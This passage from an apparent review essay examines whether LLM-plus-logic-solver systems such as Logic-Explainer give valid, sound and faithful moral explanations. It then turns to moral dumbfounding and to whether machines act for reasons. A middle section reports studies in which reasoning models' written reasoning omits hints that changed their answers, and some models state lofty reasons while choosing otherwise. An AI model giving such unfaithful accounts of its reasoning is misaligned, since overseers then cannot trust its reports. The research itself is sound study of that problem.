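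An explanation counts as "valid" here if the solver and the language model arrived at the same norm, even if that norm is wrong. Measured against the annotators' labels, the system scored 57.6 on the easier sentences and 58.6 on the harder ones, where 100 means naming every violated norm and no others. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 54.5 and 54.1, and people scored 85.1 and 83.4. On the easier sentences, the share of valid explanations nearly tripled, while the score for choosing norms improved by three points.

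About 82% of the invalid explanations that the researchers checked by hand lacked only a premise that someone could reasonably add. Others could not be repaired. For "I let my kids get ice cream for every meal", the model listed tooth decay, obesity and mood swings, and concluded that the parent had violated the norm of liberty. When the researchers gave the system the correct norm in advance, the solver accepted explanations for 247 of the 311 sentences within four rounds. The researchers completed the rest themselves and published the whole set.

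The solver can also accept a faulty proof because it matches names that are only similar. One published proof concerns someone who lifted their parents' credit cards. It matches "their credit cards" with "lifting credit card without permission", at a similarity of 0.81, and so derives theft from the cards alone rather than from the act of lifting them. The same steps would derive theft if a daughter returned her parents' cards. The proof's total score was 0.296, well above the cut-off of 0.13.

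GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably write better premises and cleaner rules. But a better model would not change what the test measures. Every sentence in the test described an act already judged unacceptable, so Logic-Explainer had to identify which norm the act violated but did not have to decide whether the act was wrong.

### Newer models, and solvers that allow exceptions

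Logic-Explainer's rules have no "not" conditions, so they cannot express an exception. For the test sentence "I ran a red light as I was late for a meeting", the model's draft included the premise that being late does not justify breaking traffic laws. This is the only premise that addresses the driver's excuse, and the rule format cannot express it.

Later systems do allow exceptions. *LOGicalThought* (2025) prompts a language model to write facts, rules and priorities for ErgoAI, a logic programming system. The model labels each rule and can declare, for example, that the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) has models translate legal texts into a similar format, with markers for what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted.

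Exceptions are also where the translation tends to go wrong. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested whether leading language models could recover exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, from written norms. The models had persistent trouble with nesting and with attaching an exception to the right rule. Ross's accident shows what is at stake. The man must keep his promise unless someone is in danger, unless another helper is there. A model that attached the second "unless" to the wrong rule might write:

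```
must_keep if promised, not danger, not other_helper.
```

When the doctor arrives, the man ought to go and meet his friend, but this rule cannot produce that conclusion. A solver would not detect the problem, because the program is consistent and every derivation from it is correct.

The word "not" can mislead a translator. In the answer set solver Clingo, "not P" is default negation, as in the library program, so "she did not consent" and "nobody recorded her consent" can end up as the same condition. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) recommends Clingo as a partner for language models, partly on the mistaken ground that its "not P" means P is false, as in ordinary logic.

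Much of this work concerns law, where the norms are already written down. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads legislation and writes rules, each with a reference to the paragraph it comes from. Software checks the references, and a solver applies the rules. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) limits the language model to judging the vague legal elements in cases of online hate speech, while a fixed tree of rules determines how all the elements combine. The system reached a precision of 0.86, meaning that 86% of its positive classifications were correct. Both designs need an authoritative text, but a moral rule has no such text to cite, so a critic who rejects the rule can't check it against a source.

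Measured results about morality itself are scarcer. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model extract moral dilemmas from four classic novels and write each one as a premise P and two duties, D1 and D2. The solver Z3, which determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then checked that the agent could fulfil either duty but not both. For Ross's promise, the encoding would be:

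```
P:   not (keep and help)
D1:  keep
D2:  help
```

P is compatible with each duty separately but not with both together, so the dilemma passes. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The check relies on P being true, and the language model wrote P too. If the man could have telephoned his friend and come an hour later, P would be false, but Z3 would still accept the dilemma as real. The check also does not determine which duty should prevail.

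The three Google DeepMind researchers then used the dilemmas to train a smaller model, rewarding it for arguments that it judged better than its own alternatives. No feature of its writing earned more reward than words like "must" and "should". The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would improve the model's judgment. On ambiguous moral choices from another test, the trained model changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases when the options appeared in reverse order, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted framing of a problem more often.

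### A valid proof that a nurse did wrong

A solver can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but this does not show that the premises are acceptable or that they actually led the system to its verdict. An explanation can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Imagine that a hospital manager orders a nurse to falsify a patient's record in order to hide a mistake, and she refuses. Logic-Explainer's definitions say that disobedience towards a traditional authority figure violates the norm of authority, and they list bosses among such figures. A model could add one plausible premise, and the program would be:

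```
violates_authority(Act, Person) if disobedience(Act),
                                   traditional_authority(Person).
traditional_authority(Person) if boss(Person).
disobedience(Act) if refuses_order(Act).
refuses_order(act1).
boss(person1).
```

The derivation is flawless. It needs no matching of similar names, it uses every line, and both facts are true. The explanation would count as valid and non-redundant:

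```
The nurse violated the norm of authority, because
    she refused an order, which is disobedience, and
    the order came from her boss, who is an authority figure.
```

The moral premise is wrong. Most people would say that an order to commit fraud gives her no reason to obey, not even a weak one. They would therefore also reject the reading Ross might give, in which her disobedience counts against the refusal but the patient's safety outweighs it. The rule needs an exception for wrongful orders, and the solver cannot detect that the exception is missing.

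Having another language model review the premises might help, since it would probably flag this one. But its decision would rest on its own unstated standards, which somebody would have to judge.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict. Logic-Explainer's explanations are not faithful, at least initially, because the language model generates the violated norm before the solver has proved anything. The solver can confirm that the stated premises lead to that norm, but not that the model produced the norm because of those premises.

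When the solver itself delivers the verdict, as in the legal system with checked references, the verdict is based on the derivation by construction. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* claims the same advantage for inferences from normative reasons, which it describes as already being explicit justifications. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on models that write out their reasoning, notes that such methods avoid the problem only for structured tasks and do not extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols. Even in a structured task, the derivation does not show why the model described the nurse's act as "refuses_order" rather than "protects_patient".

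If the language model decides by itself, its written reasoning is the only explanation available. One way researchers test that reasoning is by putting a hint about the answer in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Earlier models without such training did worse, according to research that *Lie to Me* reviews.

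*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models sometimes keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. The reasoning a model writes for everyday moral verdicts may therefore be less faithful, because a model hardly needs written steps to judge that crushing a frog is wrong, though it may need several to solve an equation.

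Evidence from moral cases is mixed. For *MoReBench* (2025), human experts wrote arguments for both possible actions in 30 cases. The researchers inserted these arguments into the private reasoning of three open-weight models, replacing the models' own text. An argument for the opposite action could change a model's choice by more than the switch to a human author alone would explain. The researchers conclude that the reasoning is "likely faithful" in such cases. Their experiment shows that written reasoning can influence a choice, but it does not rule out influences that the reasoning leaves out, which the experiments with hints detect.

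*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared what models wrote before and after deciding more than 600 trolley problems. The models tended to appeal to duties before deciding and to consequences afterwards. Both may favour the same act, but someone who reads only the later explanation would misunderstand how the model approached the problem.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, one of them about a broken promise. They used other language models to classify the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The models argued from the two highest stages in 86% of responses. Kasat and colleagues put the figure for people at about 20%. Stated reasons and chosen actions mostly matched, with an association of 0.61 on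 a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, argued from high stages while choosing actions that better fit a more conventional outlook. Assigning an action to a stage is debatable, since people at different stages can do the same thing for different reasons. Where reasons and actions did match, both may simply have come from the same training.

Tests that look only at a model's verdicts miss faults in the reasoning behind them. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that a model which is right for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new or ambiguous situations. For example, a model that condemned the theft of the credit cards because the sentence mentioned credit cards would pass such a test, but it would also condemn someone for returning them.

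### People who cannot say why

People also reach verdicts they cannot explain. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who have protected sex while travelling abroad. In an unpublished study from 2000 by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy, 20% of participants at first found this acceptable. An interviewer then countered the reasons the others gave. By the end, only 32% found it acceptable. Many of those who still condemned it admitted that they could not justify their judgment, a state Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

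Haidt argues that such judgements come directly from feelings like disgust, and that people look for reasons later. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite a further result in his favour. When people had to do a distracting mental task, more of them became dumbfounded, but their verdicts did not change and they were no easier to persuade. If the verdicts had depended on reasoning, the distraction should have weakened them.

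Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, dispute this interpretation. They argue that most participants never believed the siblings' act was harmless. A participant who suspects that it will damage the family has a good reason to condemn it. The interviewer can reject that reason because the story says otherwise, but this does not change the participant's mind. She may then stop arguing and look dumbfounded, even though she knows what bothers her. According to the lecture notes, Royzman and colleagues also tried to replicate the original finding and failed.

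In logic-programming terms, the experimenter deletes "harm" from the list of facts, sees that the participant's verdict stays the same, and infers that the verdict never depended on harm. Royzman and colleagues reply that the participant's program still contains that fact. To settle the disagreement, experimenters must ask participants what they believe about the case as well as what they conclude.

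Whichever side is right, a dumbfounded person can say she has no reason, which Logic-Explainer cannot do. When the solver finds no proof, the system prompts the language model for premises that would support the norm it has already named. Haidt thinks people argue in much the same way. The model does name a norm again after each round, so new premises can lead it to a different one. But if the last round also ends without a proof, the system still returns its explanation.

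### Can a machine act for a reason?

Even a faithful explanation might only list the causes of an output, rather than give a reason for it. Philosophers have discussed whether a machine can do anything for a reason, mostly in connection with weapons.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that select their own targets. The first, which comes from McDowell, is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could follow. The second is that a machine could not act for the right reasons, even if its decisions were as good as a human soldier's. They compare such a machine with a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but is indifferent to the moral reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose, even if the soldiers never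 killed anyone they shouldn't have.

The argument needs an account of what it is to take something as a reason, and Purves and colleagues mention two. On Scanlon's account, the agent has something like a belief that the consideration counts in favour of the act. On Mark Schroeder's, the consideration strikes the agent as salient when she thinks about acting. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can have neither attitude. They do not conclude that autonomous weapons are always wrong, because other reasons may outweigh their objection, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

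*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that this argument compares machines with ideal soldiers, while real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge. It may be better to send a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason than a soldier who will probably act for a right one. This reply accepts that machines have no reasons but denies that it matters so much. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, goes further and calls the argument unsound. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* notes that military robots will make mistakes and argues that useful ones would have to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. A machine that did so would at least behave as if it were sensitive to reasons.

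Language models have revived the dispute because, unlike missiles, they regularly produce text about reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies a standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. According to the paper, current models arguably meet this standard to some extent, since they could not be useful without tracking what their users have reason to want.

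The five-line program for Ross's promise changes its verdict from keeping the appointment to helping the victims when someone adds the fact "danger". If changing an output were enough to count as recognising a reason, this program would be responsive to reasons, and so would a thermostat. A language model responds to far more kinds of consideration, including ones that nobody listed in advance, but its defenders still have to explain why this wider range of responses amounts to recognition.

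*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that nothing could do so in a system built by optimisation. Training can attach a penalty to harming a patient, but the system will weigh that penalty against everything else that training rewards. A doctor who is committed to her patients' welfare rules out harming them altogether. This contrast may be too sharp, because a solver with an integrity constraint also rules out harm absolutely, and nobody credits it with commitment. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) records the sceptics' more general claim that present systems act in accordance with reasons but not for them.

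A machine's explanation can be useful whether or not the machine can act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) holds that people can judge a language model's outputs by moral norms, although designers, users and institutions remain responsible for them. Suppose a system prints that a nurse may refuse because a false record would endanger her patient. The danger is a reason for her to refuse even if the machine did not treat it as one, and she can give that reason to her manager as her own. This would not satisfy Purves and colleagues in the case of a weapon, because no person adopts the reason before the weapon acts.
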